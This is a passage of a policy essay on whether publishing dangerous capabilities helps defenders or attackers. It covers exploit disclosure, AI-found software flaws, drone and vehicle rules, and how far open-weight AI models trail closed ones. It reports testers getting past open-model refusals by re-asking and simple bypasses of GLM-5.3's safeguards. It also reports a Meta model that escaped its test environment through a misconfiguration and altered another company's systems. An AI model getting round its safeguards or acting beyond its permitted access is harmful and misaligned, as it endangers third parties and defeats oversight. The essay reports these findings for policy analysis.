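He also doubts that anyone could have contained GPT-2 for long. Training it cost roughly $50,000 in 2019 and, by his estimate, $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost at around $20.

The critics were right that publishing GPT-2 would do little damage. That is weak evidence about stronger models, because GPT-2 was not good enough to do much damage whoever had it. The outcome also did not support the comparison with software, where disclosing a flaw helps developers fix it. No comparable fix followed GPT-2's release, and even OpenAI's later classifier missed most AI-written text.

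### Why the answer differs between fields

Applied to software, pathogens and drones, the framework gives different answers.

| | Software flaws | Pathogens | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Less often, outside state programmes | Mostly, because shops sell finished drones |
| Who can use it? | Almost anyone, if the attack code is public | People with laboratory skill | Almost anyone for a finished drone, hobby builders for open designs |
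| Does a defence exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | For some diseases | No cheap one that works everywhere |
| How does it spread? | Automatic updates, or slowly by hand | Trials, factories and clinics | One site at a time |

Openness helps defenders most in software, because a patch removes the flaw completely and costs almost nothing to copy. In biology, attackers need more skill, but a defence may take years or never come. Shevlane and Dafoe cite HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. If researchers could develop a treatment quickly, publishing might still favour defence.

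Large targets are hard to defend against drones. An oil refinery has many vulnerable points, and a drone can approach from any direction, so guards cannot simply block its path. They can learn something about how a drone behaves from open flight code, but that won't stop one already in the air. The code may not help attackers much either when a shop-bought drone is good enough.

### Does published exploit code speed attacks or repairs?

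Software is also the field with the best data. Researchers who discover a flaw sometimes publish exploit code, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Supporters of publishing it argue that it helps companies test their defences and gives them a reason to patch, according to SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 study with the security company Kenna, tested that argument on data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 days for others. Waiting for a patch may explain some of the extra ten days, but there was no sign that releasing the code early sped up repairs. Tools for detecting the attacks also came later.

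Exploited flaws with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it. The code may not have caused all of the difference, because flaws in popular software attract both researchers and criminals. Cyentia's figures imply that attackers had used 20 per cent of the flaws with public code and under 3 per cent of the rest. Yet about two thirds of exploited flaws had no public code, so attackers often manage without it.

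These results are evidence against publishing before a patch exists, but this is unusual. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at 11,079 public exploits and found that 14 per cent came out before the patch. On average, an exploit came out 37 days after the patch.

Once a patch exists, the effect of disclosure depends on how fast people install it. Cyentia found that organisations fixed half the flaws in their Google and Microsoft software in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP business software. If they fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, 31 per cent of the Google and Microsoft flaws and 97 per cent of the Linux and SAP flaws would still be open after 37 days. Disclosure could therefore help one software maker's customers while exposing those of another.

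In open-source projects, attackers can read a patch and work out the flaw it fixes. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with public fixes and found that for 97.1 per cent of them, the fix was visible before the official disclosure, by a median of 18 days. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) recommended keeping security fixes out of public code until the release that contains them. There is therefore a good case for a few weeks of secrecy, even in open-source software.

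AI speeds up the writing of both exploits and patches, which may change the balance between attackers and defenders. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) used a model to estimate that the share of systems open to attack through a given flaw peaks at 41 per cent after 55 days. In the model, instant exploits raised the danger markedly, but faster patch-writing made little difference, partly because most flaws already have a patch when they become public. These results suggest that defenders would gain more from installing patches faster than from writing them faster.

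### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In 2026 AI increased the number of known flaws in some widely used software. In April Anthropic gave a group of American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws. By June these firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as their 2025 average, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026).

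When the total grows this fast, the share of flaws that attackers exploit can be misleading. If the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 and the share stays at 1.4 per cent, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. The number of victims may grow more slowly, since attackers can switch from one flaw to another without breaking into more systems.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. According to company figures that Mosk cites, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet disclosed. Mosk thinks fixing flaws, rather than finding them, may become the bottleneck. Volunteers who maintain free software can't check thousands of reports quickly.

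Large companies seem to cope better. Mosk compared firms that had early access to the model with Chinese companies that could not get it. By that comparison, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of those firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

That fall does not mean there were fewer attacks. In a comparison with large firms outside China, Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws, which stayed at about 6.5 a month while total disclosures grew. The newly found flaws were mostly ones that attackers were not using. Defenders may have found some of them before attackers could use them, but there is no direct evidence of that yet, because the number of flaws already under attack when disclosed did not fall. The study covers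 only 13 firms with access, and exploited flaws are rare, so it could have missed a moderate rise or fall.

None of this is evidence about open release, because Anthropic gave the model only to defenders it chose. Mosk's results support giving defenders a head start, but he expects the race to depend on the two sides' relative capabilities once attackers have comparable models. Independent researchers had no access, and those who had specialised in the chosen firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Chinese and Russian firms could not use the model either. Open release would have given all these researchers and firms access, but attackers would have got it on the same day.

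### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a free programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, had to fix two critical flaws quickly. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found several bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, developed working attacks on these bugs and told the PHP Foundation. The case shows how quickly fixes and attacks follow a disclosure, but it is not a test of open-weight models.

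The PHP2Shell patches came out on 21 October, but word of the flaw had already leaked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon traced one attempted attack to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached its decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix, and that attempts came from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours. Mass activity began soon after the patches appeared.

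Ordinary problems slowed defenders. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Some websites went offline as a precaution.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found confirmed attacks but not the feared mass exploitation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. It's hard to know, because there would be few attacks whether the response worked or the alarm was needless. Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP, so attackers may keep finding targets for years.

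The case supports the usual practice of warning privately before publishing a fix. It also shows that this practice is fragile, because a leak gave some attackers a head start of several days.

### What would decide between the letter and Amodei

The July 2026 letter on open weights says defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to those attackers use. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more. The letter's example is cyberattacks and Amodei's is biology, so both could be right.

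Even in software, defenders can get comparable models without open release, as Apple and Microsoft did. The letter's argument is strongest for defenders that no AI company would think to give access to, such as small hospitals or the volunteers who maintain an obscure but widely used program.

A downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview is probably close, and its release could directly test whether openness helps defenders of software more than attackers. Analysts should then count the flaws that attackers exploit, rather than the share of known flaws exploited, separately for software that updates itself and software that doesn't. If the count rises for both, Amodei's doubts apply to software as well. If it rises only where updates are slow, governments would do better to speed up patching than to restrict models. If it falls for both, the letter's claim holds for software.

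Today's records are too poor to show whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 exploited flaws and found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7 per cent. Most of their exploitation dates were just the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Software makers could cheaply improve the records by publishing when they learned of each flaw and when they fixed it.

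For pathogens, the answer depends on how much time a model would save an attacker and how long a vaccine or treatment takes to reach the public. Tests before release can estimate part of the time saved. Governments could use exercises to measure the time needed to deliver a vaccine or treatment, which depends on factories, regulators and health services. The answer also depends on how much defenders would lose if only vetted laboratories could use the most capable models. If vaccine researchers could do nearly all their work under that restriction, publishing the weights would mainly help everyone else, including attackers. Protection already in place before an outbreak, such as clean indoor air and stockpiled masks, would strengthen the case for openness because it works without waiting for a vaccine.

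For drones, the answer depends on how much it costs to protect an ordinary site and whether attackers need open flight code. If a cheap system could reliably stop drones at thousands of sites, publishing better flight software would be much less risky. Until such a system exists, defenders gain little from open code, and the risk depends on how much the code adds to what an attacker can already buy.

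## Can rules on drones and vehicles stop attackers and spare hobbyists?

Until someone builds a cheap defence against drones, governments have to rely mainly on rules. These apply to the pilot, the aircraft or the place where it flies. Cars and trucks have had similar rules for about a century. Hobbyists have good reason to obey these rules, but someone planning to kill people does not. A rule can therefore stop an attacker only if it works without the attacker's cooperation or helps the police tell attackers from everyone else.

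### What a drone owner has to do

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sorts drones into three weight classes: micro drones under 0.55 pounds (250 grams), small drones up to 55 pounds, and large drones above that. Hobbyists do not have to register micro drones. Registering heavier ones costs $5 for three years and takes about five minutes, according to PolicyRisk. Hobbyists also take a free online safety test. Commercial pilots must register every drone and pass a supervised exam. The European Union adopted common rules in 2019, and they have applied in full since January 2024.

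| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Hobby drones over 250 g; all commercial drones | Owners of drones of 250 g or more, and of lighter ones with a camera unless they are toys |
| Test | Online for hobbyists, supervised exam for commercial pilots | Online for most drones of 250 g or more; a further exam to fly mid-sized drones near people |
| Usual height limit | 400 feet | 120 metres (394 feet) |
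| Identity broadcast | Any drone its owner has to register | Most new factory-built drones of 250 g or more; governments can require it for others in set zones |
| Built-in no-fly limits | Not required | Most new factory-built drones must warn the pilot, but need not refuse to fly |
| Home-built drones | Must broadcast, or stay at an approved site | Generally exempt from broadcasting; heavier ones must stay far from people |

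The American rules are stricter on home-built aircraft, while the European ones put more of the burden on manufacturers. Both use weight to decide who has to comply. That makes sense for preventing accidents, since a heavier drone does more damage when it falls on someone, but weight is a poor guide to misuse. A very light drone can still film a target, which is all the Christchurch killer used his for. Manufacturers also design drones to stay under the weight threshold. DJI's Mini 4 Pro weighs just under 250 grams, and it was by far the most common model in a large American study.

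It is hard to tell how many owners comply with the registration rule. FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 371,334 recreational registrations in November 2025, while GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) cites an FAA forecast of 1.87 million recreational drones for that year. One registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones, which explains part of the gap. But the trade site DroneXL (2026) suggests that many hobby pilots either don't know they have to register or don't bother.

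Registration and testing rules would do little to stop an attack even if everyone complied, since an attacker can register honestly and still carry it out. But registration can help the police trace a drone they recover, and the tests teach people to stay away from airports and aircraft, which addresses a much more common danger than terrorism. For these benefits, it is reasonable to require hobbyists to pay a few dollars and study for an evening.

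### Remote ID and the silent drone

Remote ID, which the FAA calls a digital number plate, is a radio broadcast of a drone's identity and position. The signal also gives the pilot's location or, if it comes from an add-on module, the take-off point. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, describes three ways to comply. A pilot can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a module to an older one, or fly without it at an approved site. Only recognised hobby organisations and educational institutions can apply for such a site, so a hobbyist who builds drones alone and has no club nearby needs a module.

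The FAA wanted drones to report over the internet as well, but it dropped that plan after public protests and technical difficulties. A receiver therefore has to be within about ten miles of the drone, often much closer.

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study by several universities, found that half of commercial drone registrations and 31 per cent of recreational ones listed a Remote ID device in April 2025. These figures come from registration records, though *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reported them as the shares of drones that were broadcasting. Some hobbyists without a device may fly only at approved sites, and some who list one may not use it.

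Police have also struggled to use the signals. When GAO did its audit, an officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's name. The agents usually answered within 48 hours, but a typical flight lasts less than 35 minutes. All seven police agencies GAO consulted said they would need the information in real time.

GAO reports that the FAA has since built a lookup tool and, in March 2026, showed local police how to use an app with registration data for drones flying nearby. The Justice Department chose not to take part and has no direct access. Officials had expected to finish a Homeland Security app by August 2025, but it remains an open item in the audit.

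An attacker can fly without Remote ID, but the drone would stand out if nearly every lawful one broadcast. Suppose that over a season the police detect 1,000 drones near a stadium, one of which belongs to an attacker and doesn't broadcast. If half of the lawful drones don't broadcast either, officers have about 500 drones to investigate. If only 5 per cent of the lawful ones don't, officers have about 51. Remote ID's value against attackers therefore depends on how many hobbyists use it, and too few seem to use it now for a missing signal to mean much.

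Hobbyists object to the loss of privacy. The public cannot look up a pilot's name, but anyone nearby with a suitable phone can see where the pilot is standing. Some pilots fear this will attract thieves or angry neighbours. Tyler Brennan, who ran an online shop for racing drones, sued the FAA, arguing that the constant tracking was a warrantless search. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected his challenge because people generally fly drones in public view. The court left open later challenges to how officials use the data.

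The other complaint is cost. A basic module costs a few tens of dollars, which is trivial for the owner of a $2,000 camera drone but more noticeable on a home-built racer. Someone with a dozen model aeroplanes has to buy several modules or keep moving one between them. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main American club organisation, sought easier terms for traditional models, which rarely leave the club field. In September 2023 the FAA admitted that many operators might find it "difficult or impossible" to comply in time, and gave them six more months before it would normally enforce the rule.

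### DJI drops its no-fly zones

Geofencing can prevent a dangerous flight rather than help trace the pilot afterward. The software uses satellite navigation to find the drone's position, compares it with a stored map, and blocks the drone from taking off in a forbidden area or entering one. DJI introduced the feature voluntarily in 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules.

The best evidence on how well it worked comes from Tampa, Florida. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, used a DJI receiver to track the company's drones for 19 days in 2018. They recorded 258 detections of 77 drones:

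- none in a Restricted Zone, where a pilot could fly only after DJI had unlocked it;
- two in Authorization Zones, which a pilot with a verified account could unlock;
- 129, exactly half, in Enhanced Warning Zones, where the pilot could override the limit in the app.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing worked only when it restricted flight. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group. Perhaps few hobbyists want to fly beside a runway, so some of the Restricted Zones might have been empty without the software. A flight in a warning zone could also be legal.

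On 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) began turning its Restricted Zones in the United States into Enhanced Warning Zones, the type many Tampa pilots had flown in. It had started making similar changes in Europe a year earlier. DJI argued that pilots are responsible for their flights and that regulators had chosen not to require geofencing. It also said that pilots with instant FAA approval, including rescue teams, still had to wait for someone at the company to unlock their drones, and that its map did not always match the FAA's. The company denied any political motive and said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but published no figures for this. According to the Lowy Institute, DJI announced in November 2025 that it would remove the hard limits worldwide.

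The US Remote ID rule requires a broadcast, and the EU requires a warning. DJI's account is therefore more accurate than the Lowy Institute's, which lists the American and European rules among those that require geofencing.

The limits did delay rescue teams, but DJI could have reduced those delays by approving emergency services faster while keeping the limits for everyone else. The company would then still have had to decide who could fly, which it evidently no longer wanted to do. Manufacturers can remove safeguards they added voluntarily whenever they no longer want to keep them.

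Nobody has shown how the change affected safety. DroneXL reports early results from ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, a follow-on study with 166 sensors at 64 locations. In the mapped areas around airports, 58 per cent of flights went above the listed height limit. DroneXL describes this as a real safety problem that geofencing used to prevent, but there is no comparable figure from before January 2025, and some of the pilots may have had special permission. Most of the recorded flying was tame, with drones hovering in place about half the time and 58 per cent of flights staying within 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) of the pilot.

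### Why home-built aircraft escape

Rules for manufacturers don't apply to someone who assembles a drone from parts. The builder chooses the flight software and whether it includes a map of no-fly zones. ArduPilot and Betaflight are open source, so even if their volunteers added a compulsory limit, anyone could publish a version without it. American law requires the builder to fit a Remote ID module, but nobody checks for one before the first flight.

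Home-built drones are also harder to find. The ASSURE sensors identified over 96 per cent of the drones they detected as DJI models, but according to DroneXL they missed drones that do not broadcast, including home-built aircraft and many racing drones. The Lowy Institute says radio detectors can struggle to identify custom-built drones and radar can miss small ones. It also says people can disable the limits on factory-built drones.

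Factory limits would still help somewhat against attackers who buy a finished drone because they cannot build one. The limits might make these attackers spend weeks learning, give up, or buy parts and ask questions that somebody reports. They would do much less against a group that already has an experienced builder, as groups in Ukraine do. Police records rarely describe an attacker's skill, so nobody can say how common each kind of attacker is.

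Beijing went much further on 1 May 2026, when it banned the sale, rental and import of drones and gave existing owners three months to register with the police (Caixin Global, *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1*, 2026). It also limited storage within the Sixth Ring Road to three drones or ten components. Because the limit covers components, it can reach people who build their own drones, which DJI's geofencing never could. Newsday (2026) notes that the authorities had long stopped people from flying drones in the city.

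A ban in Beijing burdens nearly everyone who flew drones there for fun or for work. It might make an attack harder to prepare in the city, but drones are small, and a determined attacker could bring one from another city. Shenzhen planned to open 75 per cent of its airspace to drones in 2026, so even within China officials disagree about how much restriction is worthwhile.

### Local police get counter-drone powers

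If an attacker ignores the rules, someone may have to stop the drone in flight by jamming its radio link, taking control of it or physically bringing it down. Until recently, American local police could not legally do any of this, because interfering with a drone could break laws on wiretapping, computer hacking and the destruction of aircraft.

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. The act exempts trained state and local officers from some of those laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026). The powers took effect under a federal rule dated 1 July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two certificates. One, which officers can earn online, covers detecting drones and warning their pilots.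 The other covers disabling or seizing drones and requires two weeks of residential training with the FBI, or a shorter course for officers who work only in prisons.

The safeguards for lawful pilots are fairly strong. Officers must have a credible threat before they act against a drone, and their response must be proportionate. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that agencies must:

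- give the FBI 30 days' notice of an operation that may involve disabling drones;
- notify air traffic controllers within five minutes of switching on the equipment;
- delete intercepted communications within 180 days, with narrow exceptions.

An agency that knowingly skips a required notice can face a fine of up to $100,000.

Because the powers require thirty days' notice, they mainly protect events planned well ahead, such as a football final. They don't help when a drone appears unexpectedly over a school. Prisons and other permanent sites are an exception because they can get standing plans that last up to a year.

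So far, few officers can use them. By 1 July the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with about 18,000 police agencies. Demand is much greater. The football World Cup began on 11 June, and by 20 June federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around its American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Most of those pilots were probably careless rather than violent, but officers have very little time to tell the difference.

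Jamming can also disrupt other people's communications. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, has asked US communications regulators to reconsider their reading of the law on jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations* (2026). The Lowy Institute warns that attackers might choose frequencies the authorities are reluctant to jam, such as those used by emergency services. A drone that officers bring down can land on someone. The powers expire at the end of 2031 (FCC, 2026), so Congress will have to decide whether to keep them.

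Ordinary penalties remain the main threat to careless pilots. FAA (2026) announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations between 2023 and 2025, and action against eight pilots' licences during 2025. The legal maximum is $75,000 per violation. With only 18 fines and more than 800,000 registrations in the country, a pilot who broke the rules had little reason to expect one. The agency's stricter 2026 policy requires legal action when a flight endangers the public or violates airspace restrictions, which could deter more hobbyists from breaking the rules. A fine would add almost nothing to the deterrent for somebody planning a bombing, who already risks decades in prison.

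### When the tool is an ordinary car

Vehicles are the most accessible of these tools, and a driver who intends to hit people looks like any other driver until the last few seconds. *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019), compiled for the Mineta Transportation Institute, an American research centre, lists ramming attacks over 56 years. Seventy per cent of the attacks it lists happened in the last five years of that period.

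Cars and trucks had not become much easier to get in those five years, so availability cannot explain the rise. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had publicly urged followers to use vehicles, and news coverage of each attack spread the idea, much as it did with dynamite in the nineteenth century. Some attackers had no link to terrorism.

| Attack | How the driver got the vehicle | Protection on the street | People killed |
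|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, July 2016 | Rented a 19-tonne truck | No barrier able to stop it | 86 |
| Berlin, December 2016 | Hijacked a truck and shot its driver | No barrier able to stop it | 13, including the truck's driver and a man who died in 2021 |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | Rented a pickup through an app | Permanent barriers out for replacement; a police car blocked the road | 14 |

Driving licences and number plates make roads safer because most drivers want to keep their licence and avoid fines. Licences and plates also help the police find a driver who flees. People who ram vehicles into others on purpose often expect to die or be caught at the scene, so being traceable does little to deter them.

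Rental checks happen earlier, when the company can still refuse to rent out the vehicle. In 2018, the UK government started a voluntary security scheme for rental companies that includes training staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. But checks can only catch warning signs that are in a customer's records or that staff can see at the counter. Turo, the app that the New Orleans attacker used, said he had no criminal background that would have identified him as a threat. The soldier who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas the same day had also rented through Turo and passed its checks. Stricter rules would inconvenience millions of renters, and an attacker could still use his own vehicle or steal one, as the Berlin attacker did.

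Automatic braking systems use sensors to detect obstacles and apply the brakes if the driver does not. German media reported that such a system stopped the Berlin truck after 70 to 80 metres, whereas the truck in Nice travelled well over a kilometre. The braking probably saved many lives, though the crowds and streets differed too much to compare the death tolls directly. Engineers designed these systems to help inattentive drivers, and the systems may not stop a determined one.

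In 2024, the US road-safety agency adopted a rule requiring automatic braking in new cars and light trucks. It estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year in ordinary crashes, so the case for it doesn't depend on weakening attacks, though it might also do that. Older vehicles without automatic braking would remain on the road for many years, and an attacker could use one.

### Barriers and where attackers go instead

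A street barrier can stop a vehicle whatever the driver's record or intentions. Engineers rate steel posts, called bollards, by the weight and speed of the vehicle they can stop, and space them so that people and wheelchairs can pass. In May 2017 a driver hit pedestrians along several blocks near Times Square in New York, killing one and injuring about 20, before bollards stopped his car.

Barriers fail when they have gaps. The New Orleans attacker drove around the police car and along the pavement. In Magdeburg, Germany, in December 2024, a driver entered a protected Christmas market through a gap left for emergency vehicles and killed six people. Ambulances, deliveries and residents need to get in, so most busy streets need some movable barriers, which someone has to maintain and operate correctly every day.

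Attackers may also choose another target, which researchers call displacement. There is no good study of how often this happens with ramming attacks, but there is related evidence. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. But when the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures against ordinary crime in 2009, they found displacement in about a quarter of the observations and benefits to nearby places about as often. Terrorists may be more persistent than burglars, so that result is only a rough guide.

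Some attackers stopped by a barrier will go elsewhere, which reduces the barrier's value but rarely cancels it. Suppose each attack on an unprotected festival would kill ten people on average. If barriers make half of the attackers give up and the other half move to another street, where they kill six on average, deaths per planned attack fall from ten to three. If every attacker moved to an equally crowded street, the barriers would save nobody. Protecting the most crowded places first therefore makes sense, because an attacker who goes elsewhere will usually find fewer people.

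Barriers also burden lawful users less than most other measures do. Car enthusiasts keep their cars, though drivers lose access to a few streets, many of which were already closed for events, and pay for the barriers through taxes.

### What carries over to software

Bollards are the cheapest and fairest protection against vehicle attacks. They stop trucks but let people on foot through, so a city can block vehicles without having to judge anyone's intentions. Drones fly over barriers, and no equally simple device stops them, so police have to identify each drone and decide what to do about it within minutes. Governments therefore rely more on rules for drone pilots and manufacturers.

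Hardly anyone builds a truck at home, so a braking requirement for a few dozen manufacturers will eventually reach nearly every truck. The same approach would work less well for drones, since many hobbyists build their own. When people can easily make a tool themselves, a rule on manufacturers mostly affects those who would have bought a finished product anyway.

An open-weight model is even harder to control through its manufacturer than a home-built drone, because people can copy an altered version without building anything. Those copies also don't wear out, so age won't take them out of use as it eventually will trucks without automatic braking.

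A model also has no equivalent of a number plate. A car or drone has to appear in public to hurt anyone, and police can watch for it there. Someone can run a downloaded model at home unnoticed, and the first visible step may be an email, an attack on a server or an order for DNA. Rules about place can then apply only to the services and targets the attacker reaches.

Societies can tolerate weak controls on who drives partly because even the attacker in Nice could hit only the people in front of him, and police stopped him within minutes. A government that wants to control AI models capable of far greater harm cannot rely on finding the copies after release, as it can with an unregistered drone. It has to either act before someone publishes the weights or find a legal way to regulate the people and companies that share and use the copies.

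## What can law do once model weights are public?

A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban accounts, repair safeguards later or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The refusals trained into the model remain, but AISI's testers did not need to remove them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, they asked again until it complied.

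Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages after its own safety evaluations, but the model still lacked strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI, so the comparison needs an outside check, though AISI had a similar experience with other open models.

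Lawful users often want a model that nobody can change or withdraw, so any law that restored the developer's control would take away part of what they value.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders can use the months before open models catch up, so several groups have tried to measure the gap. In July 2026 AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months for cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it had only a few networks to test on.

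Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, using GLM-5.3. Estimates for general ability are shorter. They come from Epoch AI, from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and from the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source and date | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
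| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch AI's index of general ability | 4 months, on average since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general benchmark score | About 3 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the date of measurement as well as the benchmark. Raschka takes an open model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. None had by 3 December, so it had reached 93 days.

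It is unclear whether the gap in cyber skills is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its July figure was smaller, but Barry's October figure, which came from different tests, is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI also warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. All these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models, so open models trail the best private ones by more than the measured gap.

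The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. A law that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would therefore not affect the strongest open models.

### The arithmetic of delay

These estimates show how long people may have to wait for protection after attackers can download a new capability:

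months of exposure = months needed to build the defence − months before an open model follows − months of preparation before the closed model appeared

If the answer is negative, the defence is ready in time. Suppose a defence takes 18 months, an open model follows in 5, and nobody prepared beforehand. Exposure then lasts 13 months. It would last 15 months with the three-month gap that Raschka found, and 11 with a seven-month gap, the highest of the cyber estimates. The exact gap therefore matters little for slow defences such as replacing a water company's old equipment.

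A law that held back the open model for one month would reduce the 13 months of exposure to 12. Starting work on the defence six months earlier would reduce it to seven. To remove the exposure by delay alone, governments would have to hold back every equivalent open model in the world for 13 months. A shorter delay can still be worthwhile when the possible harm is severe.

A browser maker may need only weeks to fix a flaw, well inside a five-month gap. But once a capable open model exists, defenders have to get each new fix to users before attackers can exploit the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Government action on the next model will not slow down an attacker who already has GLM-5.3.

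### American rules that stop at publication

The United States first controlled the export of model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies would have needed authorisation to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The requirement applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, including some that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

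The US export control on model weights exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best published open one. The National Law Review suggested that companies might find this comparison very difficult to make. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. This was logical, because restricting a closed model achieves little when a better one is freely available.

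The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exemption left most open AI development outside the export rules. Tech Policy Press repeats the usual defence, that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. That is a good reason to exempt a model already on thousands of computers, but a much weaker reason to exempt the decision to publish a new one, when the developer still has the only copy. The question became less urgent in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Tech Policy Press reports that the government does not enforce the control on weights.

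An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The US government's AI risk review apparently does not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up lobby, the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exclusion makes little sense and gives Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and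 altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion is as he describes, publishing the weights could exempt the successor from government review, even though Meta will be unable to take them back.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). It restored them on 1 July.

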